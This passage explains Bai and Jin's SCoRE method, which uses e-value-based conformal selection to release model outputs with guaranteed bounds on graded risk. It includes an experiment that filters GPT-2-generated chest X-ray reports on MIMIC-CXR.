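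The marginal guarantee suits a user with a fixed limit on total harm, but it allows a system to release a few rather risky cases. The selective guarantee is more natural for reports that clinicians will rely on, though it still limits only average risk. Nine perfect reports and one with the maximum risk of 1 average 0.1, so a user who fears rare, severe errors has to account for them in the definition of L.

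### How SCoRE controls risk

Like DACS, SCoRE uses e-values, but it replaces the yes-or-no null indicator in their definition with the risk:

E[L · E] ≤ 1,

where the E inside the brackets is the non-negative e-value of a test case. A large e-value is evidence that the risk is small.

SCoRE constructs such an e-value by pooling the n calibration cases with one test case and setting a cutoff on predicted risk. If the cutoff is chosen in a way that treats all n + 1 cases alike, exchangeability implies that each case's expected share of the total risk below the cutoff is at most 1/(n + 1). Dividing n + 1 by that total risk therefore gives a valid e-value for a test case below the cutoff, and a test case above it gets zero. The test case's own risk is unknown, so SCoRE computes the e-value for every possible risk from 0 to 1 and keeps the smallest.

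For the marginal guarantee, SCoRE releases a case if its e-value is at least 1/α. The risk it adds is then at most αL times its e-value, which averages at most α. With the settings Bai and Jin recommend, this reduces to a simple rule. The system releases a case if

(1 + total risk of calibration cases predicted to be at least as safe) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This is the conformal p-value of CS with the number of failures replaced by their total risk. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, a new report is released if the calibration reports that looked at least as safe as it did have a total risk of 4 or less.

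For the selective guarantee, SCoRE releases the largest set that meets the self-consistency condition used in DACS, and the same proof works with L in place of the null indicator. This rule was often too conservative in simulations, so Bai and Jin also divide the e-values by a random number between 0 and 1, which releases at least as many cases and keeps the guarantee. In the same simulations, baselines built on general worst-case bounds released far fewer cases than SCoRE.

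SCoRE also has a version for test cases whose features are distributed differently from those of the calibration cases. This version gives more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that are more common among the test cases. The guarantee is exact if the weights are known, but holds only approximately, in large samples, if they are estimated. In four drug datasets with an artificial shift in molecular weight, SCoRE with estimated weights still controlled the risk.

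### Which reports to release first

The guarantees hold for any score fixed before calibration, but the score determines how useful the released set is. Bai and Jin let the user assign each case a reward and measure power as the expected reward of what the system releases. If all rewards are equal, the best score in large samples is the expected risk.

When rewards differ, the best ranking depends on the guarantee. For the marginal one, it is expected risk divided by expected reward. For the selective one, it is

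(expected risk − α) / expected reward,

with the lowest values first. A case with expected risk below α lowers the average and makes room for riskier ones. The score ranks those riskier cases by how much of that room they use up for each unit of reward.

The language-model experiment again used MIMIC-CXR and the GPT-2-based report generator. Bai and Jin used 100 of 600 X-rays to tune the features for predicting risk. They split the other 500 at random into 200 for training, 100 for calibration and 200 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. A wrong label counted as one point if the radiologist's report marked the finding as present, and half a point otherwise. A report that missed one finding and invented another would score 1.5 points out of 14, or about 0.11 if divided by the maximum.

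The reward gave four points for each correct label that marked a finding as definitely present or absent, and one point for any other correct label. Without such a reward, a filter could favour vague reports that contain few errors only because they make few definite claims.

SCoRE kept both kinds of risk within their targets with only 100 calibration reports. Randomising the e-values brought the selective risk closer to its target and raised the reward slightly. Ranking by risk and reward together made no significant difference, probably because dividing by the reward hardly changed the order of the reports. In some simulations the order did change, and the total reward rose while the number of released cases fell.

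SCoRE requires the user to train the score on separate data, whereas OptCS and ACS allow data reuse. Bai and Jin expect this requirement to be much harder to relax for graded risks than for yes-or-no errors. OptCS can fill in "null" for an unknown test outcome, because only null cases count as errors, but an unknown graded risk could be any number from 0 to 1.
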